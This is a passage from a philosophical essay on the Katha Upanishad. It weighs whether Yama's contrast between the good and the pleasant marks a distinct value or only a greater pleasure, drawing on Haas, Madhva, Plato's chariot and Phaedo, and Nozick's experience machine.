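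Madhva doesn't think the second boon is enough by itself. Someone who knows Vishnu only as present in the fire, and not as the ruler of all souls, is not liberated, so Nachiketa also needs the third boon. Madhva takes that boon to be a question about whether Vishnu still governs souls after their liberation. The second boon remains useful after liberation, because knowing Vishnu in the fire makes the liberated soul happier.

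Haas (2019), in *Ritual, Self and Yoga*, argues that the Upanishad redefines heaven as liberation. Buddhists and others held that even gods in heaven eventually die, and defenders of Vedic ritual replied that certain rites, above all the Agnicayana, kept the sacrificer from dying there. The Upanishad's first section goes further, describing a heaven free of death and adding that whoever performs the Nachiketa fire also overcomes birth (1.17).

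Haas finds the same mixture of heaven and liberation in other Upanishads. In the *Brihadaranyaka Upanishad*, those who know brahman are released and go up to "the heavenly world". The *Chandogya Upanishad* compares the self to a dike, beyond which lies the world of brahman, where old age and death cannot follow. In the *Katha Upanishad*, the Nachiketa fire is itself a dike, and also "the highest Brahman" (3.2). These parallels show that an audience could have blended heaven and liberation, though Haas allows that some people would have kept them apart.

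The evidence from the first section is stronger, and I think it makes Haas's account of the second boon the best of the three. The wording adds some further support, since the person in heaven "rejoices" (1.12) and Yama uses the same verb for the person who has grasped the self (2.13).

The Sanskritist E. H. Johnston proposed a compromise in 1939, in which heaven lasts for ever but lacks the supreme bliss that comes with knowledge. Haas grants that the authors may have thought knowledge superior in this way, but he objects to linking the ritual with pleasures, because Yama could hardly have tempted the boy with the pleasures of this world if the ritual had just given them to him. That is true, but it doesn't rule out a heaven with pleasures of its own after death.

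If Haas is right, Nachiketa had accepted nothing merely pleasant. He already had immortality coming to him, and he asked his third question to learn more about it. This makes his refusal more consistent but also much less brave, because he wasn't risking his only chance of happiness on Yama's answer.

### What 2.10 and 2.11 add

Two later verses seem to deal with the problem directly, but both are obscure. In 2.10 the speaker says that treasure does not last and that nobody reaches what lasts through things that don't. He then says that he has laid the Nachiketa fire and has reached what lasts through things that don't. Müller, who assigns the verse to Nachiketa, removed the contradiction by adding words in brackets. In his version Nachiketa laid the fire first and "then" obtained something lasting, Yama's teaching, so the ritual becomes a preparation for knowledge.

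Alsdorf changed the Sanskrit instead, so that the speaker reaches the lasting by means of lasting things. In the *Kommentar*, Haas explains that bricks could count as lasting because the altar makes people immortal, so the altar and its parts were described as imperishable too. On this version the verse supports the ritual. It is also uncertain who is speaking. Yama would have had to build an altar he had only just named after the boy, and Nachiketa has been in conversation the whole time, with no chance to build one. Henk Bodewitz pointed out that the verb for "laying" a fire can also mean contemplating it, which the boy could have done where he sat.

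In 2.11 Yama lists what Nachiketa has given up. In Müller's translation, the list includes "the endless rewards of good deeds" and "the shore where there is no fear", which sounds much like the heaven of the second boon. If Yama means that heaven, Shankara can resolve his difficulty. Nachiketa accepted heaven earlier but has since given it up with everything else, so he deserves the praise by 2.11.

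Haas reads the list differently. The word translated as "good deeds" is *kratu*, which can mean a ritual but originally meant will or intention. Haas also takes the items in pairs, so that the boy considered whether endless willing could be the far shore and decided it couldn't. On this reading, he would have given up the idea that getting whatever he wants could save him, but kept his heaven. Madhva needs another solution because he applies the phrases in this verse to Vishnu, whom Nachiketa can't have rejected, so the boy would have to have seen God and let other things go.

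Haas admits that the sentence is hard to construe and suspects that a less skilful poet wrote this part. I wouldn't rely much on the sentence. The description of heaven in the first section is far clearer, and it supports Haas's reading.

### The everyday reading

Many modern readers take the two terms as a lesson about self-control, in which *shreyas* is lasting benefit and *preyas* is immediate gratification. The Hindu swami Krishnananda reads them this way in his talks, *The Secret of the Katha Upanishad*, where he complains that the mind is "always after immediate results" and neglects ultimate values. He compares satisfaction to scratching eczema, which itches again later, or to the relief of seeing a creditor leave the door when the debt is still unpaid. This describes hunger and anger fairly well, but it is less accurate for pleasures that don't satisfy an earlier craving, such as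 overhearing a good tune.

*The Question That Outlasts Death* (DAIV, 2026), a column in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*, draws a still more general moral from the story, that people trade their deepest questions for "smaller comforts and easier distractions". The column doesn't use the words *shreyas* and *preyas*, but it makes the same contrast. It advises readers to spend a few honest minutes on a question they have been avoiding.

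Parts of the Upanishad support this. Nachiketa's first complaint about the gifts is that they may be gone tomorrow, and the wise man of 2.2 examines his options before he chooses. Slaje's "benefit" would suit the everyday reading well.

But Yama also counts land, grandchildren and a very long life as pleasant, and these are hardly immediate gratification. If *yogakshemad* means "out of concern for getting and keeping", the fool who chooses the pleasant may be someone who saves and plans ahead. A person who gives up cake to live longer, or parties to get a better job, has chosen a later benefit over an earlier one but has not yet chosen what Yama calls the good.

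The everyday reading also leaves out the next world, whose existence the childish man of 2.6 denies. Krishnananda includes it, describing repeated birth and death as the penalty for ignorance. He says *shreyas* lies in the search for a reality that the senses can't reach. He uses his discussion of immediate results to introduce that teaching, whereas the newspaper column mentions the imperishable self once and then moves on to its advice.

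Yama doesn't think brief, honest reflection is enough to understand the self. Many people never get to hear about it, he says, and many who do hear of it don't understand it (2.7). Those who do understand it have needed a competent teacher (2.8–2.9).

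## Is the good a different kind of value, or only a greater and longer pleasure?

Yama tells Nachiketa that the good and the pleasant are different, but he also promises happiness to people who find the good, so a hedonist could accept nearly everything in the story. For a hedonist, knowledge, children and horses are worth having only for the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent. But a hedonist should still pass up a pleasure now if he expects a much better one later, and perhaps Nachiketa is doing this when he refuses Yama's gifts.

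### A hedonist's arithmetic

Suppose that the gifts would bring Nachiketa ten units of pleasure a year for a hundred years, or 1,000 in total, and that Yama's answer would instead lead to a faint but endless bliss worth one unit a year. After 1,000 years the totals would be equal, and from then on the bliss would be ahead. Even at a hundredth of a unit a year, it would catch up after 100,000 years. A patient hedonist would therefore also prefer what lasts, so Nachiketa's complaint that the pleasures are short-lived doesn't distinguish him from a hedonist.

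An impatient hedonist would choose the gifts instead. If he values each year's pleasure 5 percent less than the previous year's, the endless bliss is worth only 20 units to him now, while the gifts are worth about 199. On these figures, Yama's wise man could be a patient hedonist and his fool an impatient one.

Yama also lets Nachiketa choose how long he will live. If the gifts give ten units of pleasure a year for *n* years and the bliss gives one unit a year forever, the bliss catches up after 10*n* years and then exceeds the gifts, however large *n* is. But if the gifts also lasted forever, their total would always be ahead, and a hedonist should take them. Nachiketa might still refuse, since he doubts that anyone who has met the undying would delight in a very long life (1.28). He also thinks that pleasures wear out the senses, so he would have reason to doubt that the ten units could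 continue. Yama never offers him pleasures that are both endless and undiminished, and we would learn much more about Nachiketa's values from his reply to that offer.

This kind of sum also appears in the Upanishads. In the *Taittiriya Upanishad* (2.8), one unit of bliss is that of a strong, well-educated young man who owns the whole earth and its wealth, which is roughly what Nachiketa would have been with Yama's gifts. The text then lists ten higher levels of bliss, through spirits, ancestors and gods to brahman, each a hundred times greater than the last. Brahman's bliss is therefore 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times the young man's. Taken literally, this puts the highest good on the same scale as ordinary happiness. But in the next passage (2.9), words and mind turn back from the bliss of brahman without reaching it, so the multiplication may be meant to show that no number is large enough.

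### Joy in Yama's own teaching

In the Katha Upanishad, the wise man who recognises the god hidden in the heart gives up joy and grief (2.12), yet in the next verse a mortal who has grasped the teaching rejoices (2.13). The joy he gives up is *harsha*, which suggests excitement and pairs naturally with grief, while the verb for rejoicing comes from another root. The wise man may have exchanged passing moods for a steadier gladness. A hedonist could approve of that too, since the Greek hedonist Epicurus thought that freedom from pain and disturbance was the greatest pleasure.

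The reason for the rejoicing is harder for a hedonist to accept. In Müller's translation, the man rejoices "because he has obtained what is a cause for rejoicing". The Sanskrit word for "a cause for rejoicing", *modaniya*, can mean "worth rejoicing in". If it does here, the self is already valuable and the joy is a response to that value, as a mother's joy is a response to the good of her child's recovery. But the word can also mean "delightful", in which case the self might be good only because it delights. The grammar allows both meanings, though the first makes the "because" more informative.

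Later verses explicitly promise lasting happiness to people who see the one ruler within themselves, and "not others" (5.12). These people also have lasting peace (5.13) and recognise a "highest happiness" that nobody can describe (5.14). The word for happiness in 5.12 and 5.14 is *sukha*, which Yama has already used in an ordinary sense when he says that Nachiketa's father will sleep *sukham*, happily or soundly, once his son is home (1.11). The shared word favours a hedonist reading, though a writer describing an unfamiliar state would have had to use familiar words. Verses 5.12–14 also lie outside the part of the text that Haas attributes to one author or small circle, so they are weaker evidence than 2.12–13 for what Yama means by the good.

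The *Brihadaranyaka Upanishad* uses *preyas*, the Katha's word for the pleasant, to describe the self, which it calls dearer than a son, wealth and everything else (1.4.8). It says that someone who holds anything else dear will lose it, but that what is dear to a person who reveres only the self as dear will not perish. Yama offers Nachiketa sons and wealth, so by this usage Nachiketa could be said to choose the *preyas* when he refuses them. This usage doesn't imply hedonism, since a parent may hold a child dearer than anything without expecting the child to provide the most pleasure. But it does show that *preyas* was not always a term of reproach, and that the contrast in Katha 2.1 comes from how Yama uses the word there.

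### Translators and philosophers

Eknath Easwaran, a twentieth-century meditation teacher, translates the contrast between the good and the pleasant as one between two kinds of joy. In his version of 2.1, the choice is between "the joy of the Atman" and what seems pleasant to the senses, and 2.2 opens with "Perennial joy or passing pleasure?" Neither verse has a word for joy in the Sanskrit. Easwaran seems to have read the happiness of 2.13 and 5.12 back into the start of the lesson. This is a fair view of where Yama's teaching ends up, but 2.1 leaves open whether the good is a kind of pleasure, and Easwaran gives the hedonist's answer. His translation has also influenced scholarship. Tubaly, who works from it, writes of choosing "the perennial joy of wisdom" over the senses.

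Ralph Waldo Emerson, the American essayist, closed his essay "Immortality" (1875) by retelling the story as an example of a feeling he found in both East and West, that what matters is "not duration, but a state of abandonment to the Highest". If he is right, the good can't be measured in years of bliss. Nachiketa's refusal of the very long life Yama offers supports this reading, since that gift is pure duration. But Nachiketa also complains that the pleasures may be gone tomorrow and that even a whole life is short, so he does care how long things last.

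Some recent philosophers have asked what theory of welfare lies behind Indian praise of renunciation. Christopher Framarin's essay *Renunciation and the Good Life* (2015) discusses a group of later Upanishads about the *samnyasin*, a person who gives up ordinary life. Framarin uses the name "Precluded Pleasures Objection" for the worry that such people seem to give up the good life when they give up earthly pleasures. The same worry applies to Nachiketa. A hedonist who believes in endless bliss can easily reply that he gives up small pleasures for an enormous one. Someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself can say he gains something of another kind, but must then explain why it outweighs the loss.

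Framarin and Harris, in an essay on theories of welfare, note that scholars, including themselves in earlier work, tend to assume that a tradition's theory of welfare might be inferred from what it tells people to pursue and avoid. They argue that at least many of the commitments of the traditions they discuss are compatible with hedonism, and with the theory that welfare consists in getting what one wants, though they don't rule out other interpretations. The Katha Upanishad's advice to choose the good over the pleasant could likewise fit more than one theory. It could be like a doctor's advice to avoid sugar, which may aim only at the patient's future comfort.

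The desire theory fits this text less well than hedonism does. According to 6.14, a mortal becomes immortal when all the desires in his heart fall away. A defender of the theory could say that he still wants the self, or that having no unmet desires is as good as having them all met. But on the second view, a man who wanted nothing would be as well off as one who had got everything he wanted, and Yama would have no reason to praise Nachiketa for wanting knowledge (2.4).

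### The chariot

Yama's comparison of a person to a chariot is the best reason to think that the good differs in kind from the pleasant. In the online *Katha Upanishad*, the self sits in the chariot, which is the body. The driver is the intellect (*buddhi*), which judges and decides, and the reins are the mind (*manas*), which handles what the senses bring in (3.3). The horses are the senses, and the roads are the objects of the senses (3.4).

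The next verses describe two journeys. An undiscerning man with an unsteady mind has senses like unruly horses (3.5), and he is born again and again without ever arriving (3.7). The senses of a discerning man with a controlled mind "lightly obey the rein" (3.6), in the translation Nirmalananda Giri quotes in *The Chariot*. With a sound intellect as driver and the mind as reins, he reaches the end of the road, "the supreme abode of Vishnu" (3.9), and is not reborn (3.8).

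Yama compares the senses to a chariot's horses and their objects to the roads. A chariot can't move without horses, so he is recommending control of the senses, not their destruction. Nor are the roads obstacles. This is hard to reconcile with Shankara's claim that nobody can pursue both the good and the pleasant, since a traveller can enjoy the road as long as the horses don't choose the destination.

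The second half of 3.4 is more awkward for the hedonist. In it, the wise give the name "enjoyer" to the self in union with the body, the senses and the mind. If liberation frees the self from these, it is not clear that anyone is left to enjoy the endless bliss. The hedonist can answer that "enjoyer" here means someone who enjoys through the senses, and that the happiness of 5.12 needs no such enjoyer. That is possible, but it makes this happiness very unlike the pleasures Yama offered, and the hedonist would have to explain why both belong on one scale.

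Plato uses a similar image in the *Phaedrus*, where he compares the soul to a winged chariot with a driver and two horses. One horse loves honour, has a sense of shame and obeys spoken commands. The other wants sensual satisfaction and barely yields to whip and goad. The driver tries to steer them up to a place beyond the heavens where the soul can see truth, which nourishes it.

In *Two Chariots* (2006), Elizabeth Schiltz argues that the likeness between the two chariot images is more than a coincidence, because both are used to answer what the best life is and what justifies it. Each gives a complex account of what is inside a person. She argues that this account supports rejecting a life spent satisfying bodily desires in favour of one spent pursuing wisdom.

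A defender of the Upanishad can argue that what is good for someone depends on what that person is. In the image of the chariot, the person is the passenger and the senses are the horses, so a life devoted to satisfying the senses feeds the horses and neglects the passenger. If this argument works, the choice between the good and the pleasant is about whose good to pursue, and no amount of pleasure for the horses could replace what the passenger needs.

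The argument is strong against a life of nothing but sensual pleasure but weaker against hedonism, because the passenger's good might still be a pleasure. Plato himself calculates in the *Republic* that a philosopher-king's life is 729 times as pleasant as a tyrant's. A reader who accepted Schiltz's conclusion could still hold that wisdom is worth pursuing because it is the most enjoyable thing there is.

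Self-control doesn't settle the matter either, because it is useful for pursuing any goal, including a hedonist's long list of pleasures. *The Self-Chariots of Liberation* (2017), which compares the *Phaedrus* with the Upanishads and the *Mahabharata*, presents perfect self-control as the means of liberation and as more than moral control by reason. If self-control is a means, its value has to come from the end it serves.

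Scholars disagree about whether the two chariots have a common history. *Universe and Inner Self in Early Indian and Early Greek Thought* (Seaford, 2016) includes essays on both sides. Paolo Magnone leans towards influence or a shared source, Jens Schlieter leans towards independent invention, and Alexander Forte and Caley Smith favour independence more firmly. Schiltz's comparison could hold in either case. Independent invention would be slightly better evidence that thinking about the problem leads people to the image, although chariots were common enough in both places.

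### If the self is not undying

Someone who doesn't believe in an undying self can still accept part of the chariot argument. People have appetites that pull against their judgement, and a person whose appetites always win will often end up somewhere he didn't want to go. That is a good reason to discipline the appetites. But the Upanishad's goal for this discipline was an end to rebirth, and someone who doesn't believe in rebirth needs a different goal.

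The idea of a passenger is also open to objection. Yama can treat the senses as equipment because he takes the self to be something else, which outlasts them. If a person is simply a living body with senses and a mind, then feeding the horses feeds part of the passenger, and a good dinner benefits the person who eats it. A materialist, who denies that there is a separate passenger, can therefore reject the argument at its second step.

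Plato's version holds up better here. His driver is part of the soul and has its own desire for truth. A mortal can have that desire, and no amount of food or sex will satisfy it. So even someone who expects death to be final may have reason to give wisdom a large place in life. This supports a mixed life with the driver in charge, but it doesn't justify refusing every pleasure or prove that wisdom has a value apart from pleasure.

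If Nachiketa is mortal, whether the good is a different kind of value from pleasure depends on whether knowing the truth about death is worth something in itself. The wording of his third boon suggests he may think it is, but the chariot analogy adds no further argument for this.

### Death as a teacher in Athens

Tubaly compares the Katha Upanishad with another of Plato's dialogues, the *Phaedo*, which describes the last hours of Socrates. In both, a teacher answers questions about whether the soul survives death. Nachiketa questions Death in Death's own house, and two young philosophers, Simmias and Cebes, question Socrates at his prison bed. Tubaly thinks that both teachers want to change how their students live and ask them to detach themselves from the body and the senses.

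He also argues that the motive for this purity is mystical before it is moral. Students purify themselves to know what they really are, and good conduct follows. If so, "the good" in 2.1 is not moral virtue, and Yama isn't contrasting duty with pleasure. The text partly supports this, since Nachiketa asks about something beyond right and wrong (2.14). But morality is still a condition of reaching the self, since Yama says that nobody who persists in bad conduct can reach it (2.24).

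The dialogues differ most in what happens to the students. Socrates offers four arguments for immortality and welcomes objections. Simmias still has doubts at the end, Crito asks how to bury him, and all his friends weep when he drinks the poison. Yama mostly speaks without interruption, repeats himself and, in Tubaly's view, offers no arguments. Yet Nachiketa attains brahman (6.18), although Tubaly allows that this may have taken years of practice. Tubaly concludes that Plato prepares people for a philosophical life they must go on to lead, whereas the Upanishad aims at complete realisation.

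Tubaly therefore objects to Schiltz's conclusion, which favours a life spent pursuing wisdom, because the Upanishad ends with someone who has stopped pursuing it after attaining it. The objection is fair about the ending, but it is weaker against her account of the chariot, which is about the journey. Tubaly also reports that she too contrasts the Upanishad's final resolution with the unfinished ending of the *Phaedrus*.

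Tubaly also notes that Plato's soul remains distinct from the eternal truths it contemplates, while the atman turns out to be the same as brahman, the whole of reality. On that reading, a hedonist would struggle to describe Nachiketa's reward, because pleasure needs someone to feel it. Followers of Advaita call brahman bliss, but they mean its nature, not a feeling that someone has. Madhva held that souls are distinct from God and can be more or less happy after liberation, which a hedonist could make good sense of. So whether the good could be a pleasure depends partly on which school is right about the self. The verse about Nachiketa's own attainment (6.18) doesn't mention happiness and describes him only as free from impurity and death.

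In the *Phaedo* (68e–69b), Plato makes an argument that Yama does not. Socrates mocks people who give up some pleasures only because they want others more. He says they are temperate through a kind of intemperance, and that they trade pleasures like coins, the larger for the smaller, when the only sound currency is wisdom. This directly attacks the patient hedonist. Yama never tells Nachiketa that it would be wrong to refuse the gifts for the sake of a greater joy.

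### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a cleaner test of hedonism than Nachiketa's choice. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes in their brains. He thought we would have reason not to plug in, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to feel as if we did. The machine can supply at least as much pleasure as real life, so refusing it suggests that people value something else, although they may also distrust machines or be attached to the lives they have. We can learn less about pleasure from Nachiketa's refusal, because Yama's answer might lead to more of it than the gifts would. Nachiketa also isn't choosing between reality and illusion, since the horses and grandchildren Yama offers are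 apparently real. Someone might refuse Nozick's machine for the sake of real children and real achievements, but Nachiketa turns down real children too, so an opponent of hedonism who counts family life as good in itself also has to explain why he was right. His choice would test hedonism as directly as Nozick's does only if Yama offered him endless, undiminished pleasure and warned him that the truth would bring him none.
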